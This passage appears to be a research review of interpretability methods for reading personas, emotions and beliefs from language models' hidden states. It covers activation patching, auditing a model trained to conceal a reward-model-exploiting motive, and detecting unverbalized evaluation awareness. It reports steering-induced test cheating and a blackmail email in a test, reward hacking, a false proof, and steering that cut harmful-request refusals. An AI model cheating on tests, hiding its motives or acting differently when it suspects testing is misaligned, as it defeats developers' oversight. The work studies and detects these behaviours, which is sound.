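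Two other features distinguish playing a character from talking about playing one. When the researchers weakened them, the model stopped speaking as the character and wrote like an Assistant attempting a portrayal. The researchers call the immersed state Immersive Simulation Mode. One of its features was active in 4.3% of Assistant samples, rising to 23% when users wrote about being stressed. In some of these samples, the Assistant became theatrical and added stage directions without being asked to play a role.

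A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B was inactive at the start of 12 emotional conversations and reached the level typical of roleplay by the fourth turn. It stayed near zero in neutral conversations. But in three of the emotional conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals and didn't sound immersed. Danilov and colleagues suspect that another mechanism masked the immersion. Like Qwen's explorer score, the feature may also be responding to something else, such as the conversation's emotional intensity.

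### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. They built their basic emotion vectors from short stories the model wrote, about 1,200 for each of 171 emotion words. Each story was about a character with that emotion and didn't use the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which hidden states varied most in unemotional dialogues.

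These vectors tend to track the emotion relevant to the next words. Their scores at the colon just before the Assistant's reply correlated more strongly with the reply's emotional tone (0.87) than their scores at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

The scores can also conflict with the mood of the text. In one message, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the "terrified" score in the later layers, although the user was just as cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the danger. The model has not yet voiced that assessment, but it isn't the user's emotion.

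To separate the two speakers' emotions, the researchers also made vectors from dialogues in which each speaker had a different, randomly assigned emotion. They then used these vectors to steer Claude's reply to the message "Hi, Claude." Adding fear as the current speaker's emotion made Claude write that it didn't know what to do and needed help. Adding fear as the other speaker's emotion made it reassure the user that they were safe, and adding the other speaker's anger made it apologise.

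The second set of directions seems to combine what the other speaker feels with how the current speaker might respond. The direction for the other speaker's anger is most similar to the current speaker's directions for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". A high score on it could therefore mean that the user is angry, that an apology is coming, or both.

### Can a score reveal an emotion that a character hides?

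Sofroniew and colleagues built a probe that worked on invented dialogues but failed on ordinary documents. They also built vectors from scenes in which a speaker feels one emotion and shows another. In one scene, Cameron has lost a promotion and is privately desperate about medical bills, but calmly tells a coworker that the person who got it is a good fit.

The resulting vectors were active where someone denied or avoided a likely emotion, as in "I am not angry". In a test scene, David owes $30,000 to a man who has threatened to kill him. Without steering, David admits he is afraid. With the vector for hidden fear added, he says he is a man and not afraid of anything. The researchers concluded that the vectors represent the act of deflecting an emotion rather than the emotion underneath, and named them "emotion deflection" vectors.

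The anger deflection vector was active when Claude answered insults calmly, while the ordinary anger vector was not. It was also active when Claude wrote a politely worded blackmail email in a test scenario. But steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often Claude blackmailed anyone. If the anger deflection vector represented suppressed anger, one might expect strong enough steering with it to raise the rate.

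The team found no direction that carries a character's emotion through a whole conversation, but the model can use attention to retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens. If one person in a text is described as calm and another as angry, the matching emotion becomes active again in the later layers each time the text returns to that person. A readout from a single token may therefore miss an emotion that the model can still use a sentence later.

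The most striking mismatch between hidden states and text came from steering with the ordinary "desperate" vector. Claude had to write code that passed tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated in about 5% of attempts when the researchers subtracted the vector and about 70% when they added it. In the transcript they describe, the reasoning stays composed and shows no sign of desperation. Subtracting the "calm" vector also increased cheating, but in that case Claude wrote in capitals and asked if it was supposed to "CHEAT".

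So a direction can change what a model does without changing its tone. The researchers added the desperation, but in a transcript without steering, the desperation score also rose as the tests kept failing and dropped once a cheat had worked. This makes it plausible, though not certain, that the same direction contributes to cheating when nobody adds it.

### Emotions or situations?

The "desperate" vector may represent a situation rather than an emotion. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes that models represent situations, such as having few options left or being under observation. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotional stories would partly match the model's representations of those situations. On this view, the "desperate" vector roughly measures being stuck, and the emotion vectors miss any feature of a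 situation that has no emotional counterpart.

Peiris bases the argument mainly on Anthropic's April 2026 report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, adding vectors for positive emotions led to more destructive actions, while adding vectors for negative emotions or a "perfectionist" persona led to fewer. Perfectionism isn't an emotion, so Peiris suggests that the vectors that reduced these actions share a cautious situation. In another case, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" score fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores rose as it presented the false proof.

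Neither case rules out emotions. Worry and perfectionism can both make a person careful, and people are often satisfied with work that is wrong. Peiris also notes that the model sounded composed while cheating, and argues that real desperation should have been visible. But characters can hide what they feel, and the desperation vector did change the model's behaviour. At one point Peiris reverses the result, writing that desperation steering altered the tone and not the outcome.

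Other studies suggest caution about the labels. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that 51.5% of the top-activating tokens for such vectors had no conceptual content, such as bare numbers, compared with 66.0% for random directions. The vectors are more meaningful than chance, but their top-activating tokens often have no obvious link to the emotion. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed emotion directions from two small Qwen models. On one set of texts, this reduced the models' accuracy at judging sentiment by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions did. On a second set, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant.

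The Mythos Preview report analyses episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, but only with sparse autoencoder features and written descriptions of hidden states. Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on the same episodes. If their activations barely change while features for concealment are active, the emotion vectors fail to capture something important. Peiris also proposes measuring how similar the concealment features are to the emotion vectors. For a feature related to unsafe code, the similarity to its ten nearest emotion vectors was only about 0.13, where 1 means the same direction.

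The third check is whether features related to cheating become active before "desperate" does. Peiris argues that if they become active first or at the same time, desperation is a by-product. But in people, too, a situation comes before the emotion it causes, and the emotion can still affect what they do. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) treats interpreting a situation as one of the two core functions of emotion. The other is reorganising processing across many systems in response.

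An intervention could settle the matter, though timing can't. Researchers would hold constant the features that represent being stuck, vary only the "desperate" direction, and count how often the model cheats. Then they would hold "desperate" constant and vary the features for being stuck. If cheating changes with those features but not with "desperate", Peiris is right about this case. If it changes with "desperate" while those features are held constant, the direction is more than a stand-in for being stuck, though "desperate" may not be the best name for it.

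## What changes when persona activations are swapped between contexts?

Activation swapping, which most papers call activation patching, inserts a hidden state that the model produced while reading a different text. Unlike in descriptive patching, the state goes into the matching place in a nearly identical prompt, and researchers measure how the answer changes. Steering instead adds a direction that researchers calculated, often at a strength the model never reaches by itself.

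### Two prompts, three runs

Suppose a chat model receives the instruction "You are the bridge's engineer" and the question "Is the bridge safe? Answer Yes or No." A second prompt replaces "engineer" with "inspector" and is otherwise the same.

1. Run the engineer prompt and save its hidden states. This is the clean run.
2. Run the inspector prompt. This is the corrupted run, although there is nothing wrong with it.
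3. Run the inspector prompt again, but overwrite the hidden state at a chosen layer and token with the one from the engineer prompt. The remaining layers then finish as usual.

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the same procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The swap works if the model now completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris".

To measure the effect, researchers often use logits, the scores that the network gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference here is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". Recovery is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the swap closes:

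recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.4 after the swap, recovery is

(1.4 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.6.

A recovery of 0 means the swap did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the engineer's answer. Recovery can fall below 0 if the swap pushes the answer the wrong way, or rise above 1 if it overshoots.

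The result depends on the measure. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, the three logit differences correspond to probabilities for "Yes" of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.80, which gives a recovery of 0.78. Counting only changed answers would make the swap look like a complete success. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous measures such as the logit difference for exploratory work, because a count of changed answers misses any part of the model whose contribution is too small to change the answer alone. The choice of measure can also affect where an effect seems to be. In a test of factual recall, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that probabilities made the last token of the subject look much more important than logit differences did.

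Replacing the states of all tokens at one layer trivially gives a recovery of 1, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received in the clean run. A high recovery is therefore informative only when it comes from swapping a few states. Which states matter depends on the layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) swapped the states of single tokens between sentences about a linguist and an actor, and the position where the swap worked moved from the subject in early layers to the final token in late ones.

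### One word in the system prompt

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, swapped activations to find out how a persona affects a model's answers to exam questions. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, told the model what kind of student it was, as in "You are an Asian student." The personas differed by only one word, chosen from 16 that covered racial identities, colours, favourable traits such as "good" and unfavourable ones such as "dumb". The exam had about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The models were all very small. Most experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B for comparison.

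The personas made little difference to overall performance. Unfavourable words lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.0027 compared with favourable ones. For the swaps, Poonia and Jain chose ten pairs of personas, two of which included the neutral "helpful assistant". They kept only the questions that the first persona answered correctly and the second answered incorrectly. The counts for Llama 3.2 1B are below.

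| First and second persona | Only the first was right (used for swaps) | Only the second was right |
|---|---|---|
| Asian, Indian | 164 | 149 |
| Helpful assistant, Asian | 262 | 227 |
| Asian, Yellow | 185 | 198 |
| White, Black | 188 | 157 |
| Good, bad | 272 | 245 |
| Indian, Brown | 203 | 203 |
| Good, sharp | 71 | 72 |
| African, British | 197 | 195 |
| Helpful assistant, White | 300 | 246 |
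| Dumb, bad | 237 | 255 |

The main measure was the change in the right answer's logit after a swap, minus the average change over all four options. If the right answer gains 0.5 and the average gain is 0.2, the score is 0.3. The scores are not normalized by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so they show which parts of the model matter most, but not what share of the effect each part restores.

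Each layer of these models contains attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately. Poonia and Jain swapped the output of one of these at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B, swapping the MLPs in layers 1–3 and attention in layers 9–11 had the largest effects across all ten pairs. For the first MLP, swapping the output at the persona word alone had almost as much effect as swapping it at every token. In later layers, the effect of a swap at the persona word quickly faded.

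The early MLPs had no direct effect on the answer, so their influence must have passed through later layers. Poonia and Jain propose that the early MLPs turn the persona word into a richer representation, which attention in the middle layers then uses. To test this, they swapped individual attention heads, the separate units that make up attention within a layer, and found eight that strongly favoured the right answer and four that strongly worked against it. Five of these twelve consistently gave extra weight to racial words, and another focused on colour words. When the researchers put early MLP outputs from a "good" run into an "Asian" run, the heads that had focused on the racial word gave it much less weight. This links the early MLPs to the middle attention layers more directly than two separate swaps could.

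The larger Llama model gave similar results, but Qwen also showed large, unexplained effects in its 18th MLP and first attention layer. The single-head experiments covered only Llama 3.2 1B.

Poonia and Jain also found large effects when they replaced states from the "Asian" or "White" runs with states from the neutral assistant. They conclude that these parts of the model introduce a bias that harms its reasoning. This is doubtful because the experiment used only the 262 questions that the assistant got right and the Asian student got wrong, and left out the 227 where the reverse was true. Restoring the assistant's states was bound to look like an improvement on the questions they used, and it would probably have made the answers worse on the others. For most pairs of personas the two counts are close, which suggests that the persona word mainly changes uncertain answers, in either direction.

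### An opinion that the reply doesn't mention

A persona can also influence a long reply without changing its final answer. This is hard to measure because a model's replies to the same prompt already vary. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the reply fixed.

Two models were given posts about ethical conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. In one version, the user added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This reduced agreement with the online community's verdicts from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A keyword search of 500 replies per model found explicit mentions of the suggestion in only 4 of Gemma's replies and 113 of DeepSeek's. The search may have missed some, but most replies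 seem not to have mentioned the user's opinion.

The researchers then ran each finished reply through the model twice, once after each version of the prompt, and recorded the next-token probabilities at every point. Since the reply was the same, any difference came from the suggestion. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Recovery is then

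1 − (divergence after the swap) / (divergence before the swap).

If the suggestion causes an average divergence of 0.50 and a swap reduces it to 0.40, recovery is 0.2, or 20%.

To decide which hidden states to swap, Im and colleagues trained a small network to edit them so that the model behaved as if the suggestion were present or absent. The most influential edits were often at the question or at filler tokens such as indents, line breaks and punctuation. The researchers then discarded the edits and swapped the model's own hidden states at those positions. Swapping both the question and filler tokens recovered 16.2% of the effect in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Swapping the same number of random positions recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times less.

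The comparison with random positions shows that these states matter more than most. The question's role is unsurprising, because its tokens come directly after the suggestion and are the first that can carry it forward. The filler tokens are more interesting, since someone looking for the user's opinion would probably have started with words about blame. But more than 80% of the effect is still unexplained. KL divergence also counts every change in wording, including whether Gemma writes that an author felt "guilt" or was "suspicious", so these percentages don't show how much of the change in verdicts comes from these states.

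An edit can also bring the hidden states closer to their target without bringing the behaviour closer. When Im and colleagues trained the editing network to reproduce the other prompt's hidden states instead of its probabilities, recovery fell from 47.8% to 20.4% in DeepSeek and could become negative in Gemma.

### Moving a picture of the user

Belief self-distillation, the user-model method of Holmov and colleagues, learns which part of a hidden state is worth moving. It compresses the hidden state h of the copy that read the conversation from 4,096 numbers to 128 and adds the result to the other copy's hidden state h′:

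v = A h, then h′ ← h′ + B v.

Training adjusts the tables of weights A and B until the second copy's probabilities on multiple-choice questions about the user match those of a model given the conversation.

To test reading, the researchers trained probes to predict the model's beliefs about the user from v. They scored the probes by F1, where 1 is perfect and probes on random numbers reach 0.32. To test writing, they steered the model with the difference between the average v for two beliefs, such as "male" and "female", and measured the share of answers that changed to the intended belief. They compared this steering with steering based on full hidden states and with random directions.

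| Model | Reading: full state | Reading: 128 numbers | Writing: full state | Writing: 128 numbers | Writing: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 21% | 78% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 38% | 51% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 21% | 44% | 15% |

Compression made probes only slightly worse at reading beliefs and made edits much more effective, so the direction that best separates two beliefs for a probe need not be the one the model responds to. Replacing the learned table B with a random table of the same kind made edits less effective for 85 of 86 changes of belief in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo.

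These tests use the kind of question that B was trained on, so strong results are unsurprising. Refusals are a more independent test. Changing the inferred intent from adversarial to benign reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Random directions and changing the user's inferred gender each reduced them to 87%, so about 25 points of the 36-point drop seem to depend on the belief about intent. But "intent" may be too narrow a name for this belief. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational rather than hostile style have an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical, so the edit changes all four at once.

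They also found that probes trained on explicit statements, such as "I don't have much money", scored 0.99 on similar statements in Llama but only 0.43 on beliefs inferred from natural conversations. If models represent stated and inferred personas differently, the layers that matter for a one-word persona, such as "Asian" in "You are an Asian student", may not be the ones that matter for an inferred author or user.

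### An effect without a meaning

A successful swap shows that the swapped states can affect the output in that context, but not what they represent, because a swap moves everything the states contain. In the bridge example, a late state at the last token might carry the engineer's outlook, a confident tone or just the word "Yes".

Asking a different question can distinguish the first possibility from the last. Researchers could save the state from the engineer's run on "Is the bridge safe?" and insert it into an inspector prompt that asks "Does the bridge need urgent repairs?" The inspector's answer should move towards "No" if the state carries the engineer's outlook, and towards "Yes" if it carries only a prepared answer.

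Topic and style are harder to separate from a persona, especially when the two prompts differ by more than a word. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared neutral conversations with ones that hint at a user's race, gender or age, for instance by having the user mention celebrating Kwanzaa. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. The researchers replaced the last token's state in the neutral conversation with the one from the hinting conversation, layer by layer, and selected the layers with the highest recovery. In those layers, the size of the difference between the two states correlated with how much the film recommendations changed, at up to 0.87.

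However, Kwanzaa is also a topic, and a model could recommend related films without forming any picture of the user. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate these explanations. They did control for general damage to the model. In one test on Qwen3-8B, strongly suppressing the direction associated with race reduced the share of race-associated films by 12.8 percentage points, while suppressing a random direction had almost no effect. But the race direction may also contain the topic, so this control doesn't show which explanation is correct.

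Better controls would vary the topic and the persona separately. One saved state could come from a teacher of another background who is preparing a lesson on Kwanzaa, and another from a user whose background shows in a way unrelated to Kwanzaa. If the first changes the recommendations and the second doesn't, the topic is the likely cause. For the narrator who counts pills, the equivalent would be two passages with the same pills, chart and flat sentences, one narrated by a nurse and the other by a poisoner.

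### Personas stored in several places

According to *PatchLens*, an unchanged output after a swap means that the relevant information was elsewhere. That inference fails if the model needs information from several places at once. For example, if two tokens carry the persona, the result of swapping one depends on how the model combines them.

| Swap at one token | Either token is enough for the engineer's answer | The engineer's answer needs both tokens |
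|---|---|---|
| Engineer's state into the inspector prompt | Full recovery | No recovery |
| Inspector's state into the engineer prompt | No change | The engineer's answer disappears |

In the first column, one token is a backup for the other. The swap into the inspector prompt succeeds completely, even though the token isn't necessary. Researchers can detect this by swapping in both directions and then swapping both tokens together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends combining swaps that restore a behaviour with interventions that destroy it. Later layers may also compensate for a change, which can hide how important the original state was.

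*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) looked for such effects in Mistral-7B as it predicted how demographic groups answered opinion surveys. In some attention heads, groups that gave similar answers in reality tended to have similar activations. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their average error, so there was little effect for a swap to recover. A small gap between the clean and corrupted runs also makes the recovery formula unreliable. For groups defined by religion and party, swapping all heads in layer 11 produced a shift 1.7 times as large as changing the whole prompt did, but the shift was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Researchers should therefore check the gap before they interpret a ratio.

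Robbani tested for a backup by swapping the activations at layers 11 and 18 together for groups defined by age and party. This had little more effect than swapping layer 11 alone, which is evidence against a backup in layer 18 but not in the other layers.

A persona can also spread over many tokens as attention copies information forward. By the middle layers, swapping activations at the word "engineer" may have no effect because later tokens already carry the persona information. This could explain why the effect at the persona word faded so quickly in Poonia and Jain's work. Researchers can address this by swapping progressively larger groups of tokens and comparing each group with the same number of random tokens, as Im and colleagues did. If the prompts differ in length, researchers also have to decide which tokens correspond. Yan and colleagues avoided this by swapping only the last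 token.

### Mixtures that the model would never produce

The engineer's state occurred naturally in its own run, but the swap places it among states from the inspector's run. The later layers may never receive such a mixture in ordinary use, and they may respond through a mechanism that is normally inactive.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this risk by planting extra pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, but an intervention could activate them. The most vulnerable methods search for a single direction to swap instead of swapping the whole state. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". With three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of these methods' successes on this task depended mainly on the planted pathways, which the model never used by itself.

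Liu and Chen's control repeats the swap while keeping every unit in the later MLPs within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on unusual activity. Whole-state swaps in the unmodified models passed this check every time. But when they planted pathways in which each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, the check caught at most 2.6% of the false successes. Measuring the inserted state's distance from natural states was not a reliable alternative, because on the pronoun task the false successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones were.

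Simpler controls can at least rule out crude damage from the swapping procedure. One is to put a run's own state back, which should change nothing. Another, swapping at a very early layer, is less informative. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports almost no effect from swaps at layer 1 of audio-language models, but at that depth the answer token has received little information from its context, so the two states barely differ.

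Robbani used a more demanding control to examine a swap that backfired. For groups defined by race and religion, swapping the output of one head moved predictions away from the second group's real answers. Shuffling the 128 numbers in that output before inserting them disturbed the predictions about twice as much, but in no consistent direction, so general damage can't explain the consistent shift. Outputs from other racial and religious groups moved predictions weakly in the same direction, and the difference between their effect and the intended group's was not statistically significant. The head may have encoded that someone had a racial or religious identity, but not which one.

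## How well do readouts find perspectives that are known or suspected to be there?

Most of the readouts described so far can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers therefore train a perspective into a model, teach the model to keep it out of its text, and check which methods find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other species.

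The models with a secret word, which were used to test activation oracles, are the simplest model organisms. There are now also model organisms with a hidden motive and with an unspoken suspicion, both of which are closer to a perspective than a secret word is.

### An audit for a hidden motive

Natural language autoencoders describe hidden states without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The motive concerns the reward model, a program that scores an assistant's replies during training. An assistant learns to write whatever scores highly, so it can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

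The variant was first trained on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. For example, a user might get an odd recipe with chocolate in it, with no mention of reward models.

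The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the earlier research on the target model. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the target, search the training data, and inspect hidden states with a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the target knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than only list strange behaviours.

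Anthropic reports that auditors who had the natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time. Auditors without the autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other tools for reading hidden states. In a typical win, the auditor got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the autoencoder over the reply, and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".

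Access to the training data changed how much the autoencoder helped. Auditors who could search only the pre-training data often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so the autoencoder gave them no advantage. Auditors who could search all the data did worse, because they expected the cause to be in the later training stages and looked mostly there. The autoencoder raised their win rate. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours found in any condition. It mainly helped auditors connect the chocolate to reward models.

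A success rate of about 13% is low for a single audit, but audits can be repeated. If ten audits were independent, the chance of at least one win would be

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75,

compared with about 0.26 at a rate of 3%. Someone who didn't already know the answer would still have to recognise the right report among the ten.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using rules that two researchers had adjusted until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports. They had added a rule giving credit for evidence from hidden states, because the earlier rules undervalued it. That seems reasonable, but it makes the measured advantage depend partly on what the graders accept as proof.

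### Did the reader already know the secret?

The autoencoder's own training used only generic text, not the Oxford documents. But it started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional paper. A description that mentions reward-model biases could therefore come from those weights rather than from the hidden state being decoded, just as Li and colleagues' reader named favourite foods that its target model had never learned.

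A failure at another layer suggests that memory is not the whole explanation. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model biases. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not reward models. If they also started as copies of the audited model, they had the same knowledge as the successful autoencoder but didn't express it. In that case, the hidden states at the earlier layer must have contributed something, though perhaps only a cue that prompted the autoencoder to recall the rest.

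The same failure limits what an unsuccessful search can prove. Auditors usually apply these autoencoders two-thirds of the way through the model, and one who did so here would have missed the motive. The researchers knew where to look because others had already studied this model, an advantage nobody has with a new one. The amount of training also matters. On nine test prompts, mentions of reward-model terms generally rose as the autoencoder trained, but they also spiked about halfway through for reasons the team could not explain.

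A reader that started from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a better control. It might also work better, as Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles did when trained on the original model.

### A model that marks its suspicions

A suspicion is harder to test for than a fixed motive because it varies with the prompt, whereas a fixed motive is present in every conversation, so an auditor can try any prompt. The suspicion that developers worry about most is that the model is being tested, because tests are worthless if the model behaves well only during them.

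A model's text is becoming a poorer guide to whether it believes it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction, the model identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

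The main experiment in the same paper, from November 2026, gave Qwen3.5-27B a way to signal the belief without words:

1. The researchers generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the sign "§" to a reply whenever they believe they are under evaluation. They trained Qwen on these documents.
2. Qwen now used the sign, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. Another model edited those passages out, and further training taught Qwen to prefer the edited versions.
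3. In most tests, a system prompt told Qwen that it was an X100 model.

The training largely worked. Remarks that a question looked like a test fell from 10.1% of the original Qwen's reasoning to 3.4% of the altered model's. Remarks that the user intended to evaluate the model fell from 8.8% to 0.3%.

The sign is useful as a label only if it tracks the belief. The table shows how often the sign appeared on four sets of prompts.

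| Prompts | Told it is an X100 | Also told it is under evaluation | Also told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The middle and right columns show that the sign depends strongly on what the model is told about its situation, except in tasks with tools, which differ from its training examples. When the model isn't told, the sign mostly appears when a prompt looks like an exam. It appeared on 72.4% of the prompts where the original Qwen had remarked that the question looked like a test, compared with 16.5% of the others. It appeared on only 10.6% of the prompts where the original Qwen had suspected the user's intentions, compared with 23.7% of the others. The sign is therefore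 a better label for "this looks like an exam question" than for "someone is testing me".

Another approach is to infer the belief from a change in behaviour. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints (optional notes in Python code) more often when a task looks like an evaluation. The researchers regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of evaluation remained. Even then, the models used type hints more often in evaluation-like tasks, by 7.0 percentage points in the main model and 65.3 in a smaller one.

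### Most methods barely beat guessing

The "§" study compared three kinds of readout: ten linear probes, an activation oracle, and 22 versions of the Jacobian lens. The researchers asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The Jacobian lens is a relative of the logit lens that replaces the remaining layers with their average linear effect. It shows which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, such as "benchmark" or "customer". The researchers built every method on the original Qwen, so none could have learned what "§" meant, and they used only hidden states from before the sign appeared.

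They scored each method by its AUC, which is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen reply with the sign higher than a randomly chosen reply without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the best results at the last token before the model starts to reason, which was the best position overall.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
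| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with hints of a test) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these modest scores are inflated, because each column shows the best of many attempts. The researchers scored twelve neutral directions the same way, and the 95th percentile of those scores at this position was 0.69, higher than the best probe's median. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97. The oracle's special training also added little, since the model's best readout still reached a median of 0.58 with that training switched off.

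The failure is more puzzling because one direction can control how often "§" appears, even though its normal value hardly predicts whether the sign will appear. The researchers computed this direction from 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Its median AUC as a probe was 0.49, about chance, yet it was the most effective steering direction they found. Adding it raised the rate of "§" on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%.

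This could happen if the exam format, the model's ordinary cue, triggers the sign by a different route than an explicit statement about evaluation does. It could also happen if the model has no standing belief to read. The model may look back at the prompt and decide only when it is about to write "§", much as Llama seemed to work out after the fact whether someone else had started its reply. We can't tell from the scores whether the readout was weak or the belief had not yet formed.

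### A suspicion that nobody planted

Nobody had trained Claude Opus 4.6 to hold or mark such a belief, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no labels for it. They examined 16 evaluations, seven of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and nine of its abilities. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the autoencoder describe the hidden state at each one. Another language model then judged whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%.

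By this measure, awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's text never mentioned a test. The rate was 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software problems), and below 1% on ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

The 5% threshold comes from a sample of 50 everyday coding sessions at Anthropic. The measure wrongly flagged two of them (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations, which shows that it can flag a conversation's topic as if it were the model's belief. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may not differ from everyday coding.

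A similar doubt applies to some of the cases that look correct. The judge counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as a sign of awareness. GPQA is a well-known set of science questions, and the target model could recognise one without thinking it was being tested. The reader may also have recognised the benchmark from the content of the hidden state, even if the target model had not.

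### Three ways to move the belief

Nobody can observe the belief directly, so the researchers varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether the measure changed accordingly. They first compared evaluations with ordinary use.

The researchers also steered the model by adding or subtracting directions for "this is a test" at every layer. On all six evaluations in this experiment, measured awareness rose when they added the directions and fell when they subtracted them, even where the text never mentioned a test. But the descriptions may only reflect what the researchers put in, as with Ghandeharioun and colleagues' persona vectors.

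The remaining check changed the prompts instead of the model. Claude rewrote the user's messages in eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness was lower or unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. Realism may also be only part of what affects awareness, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness in open models depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

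Šekrst and Geld accept that some hidden state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but point out that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that represents artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond to all three checks in the same way as such a belief. Prompts that separate the two would help tell them apart. For example, a student who pastes in a homework question uses the exam format without testing the model, so a readout of the belief should stay low.

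### Where the readout found less than the text

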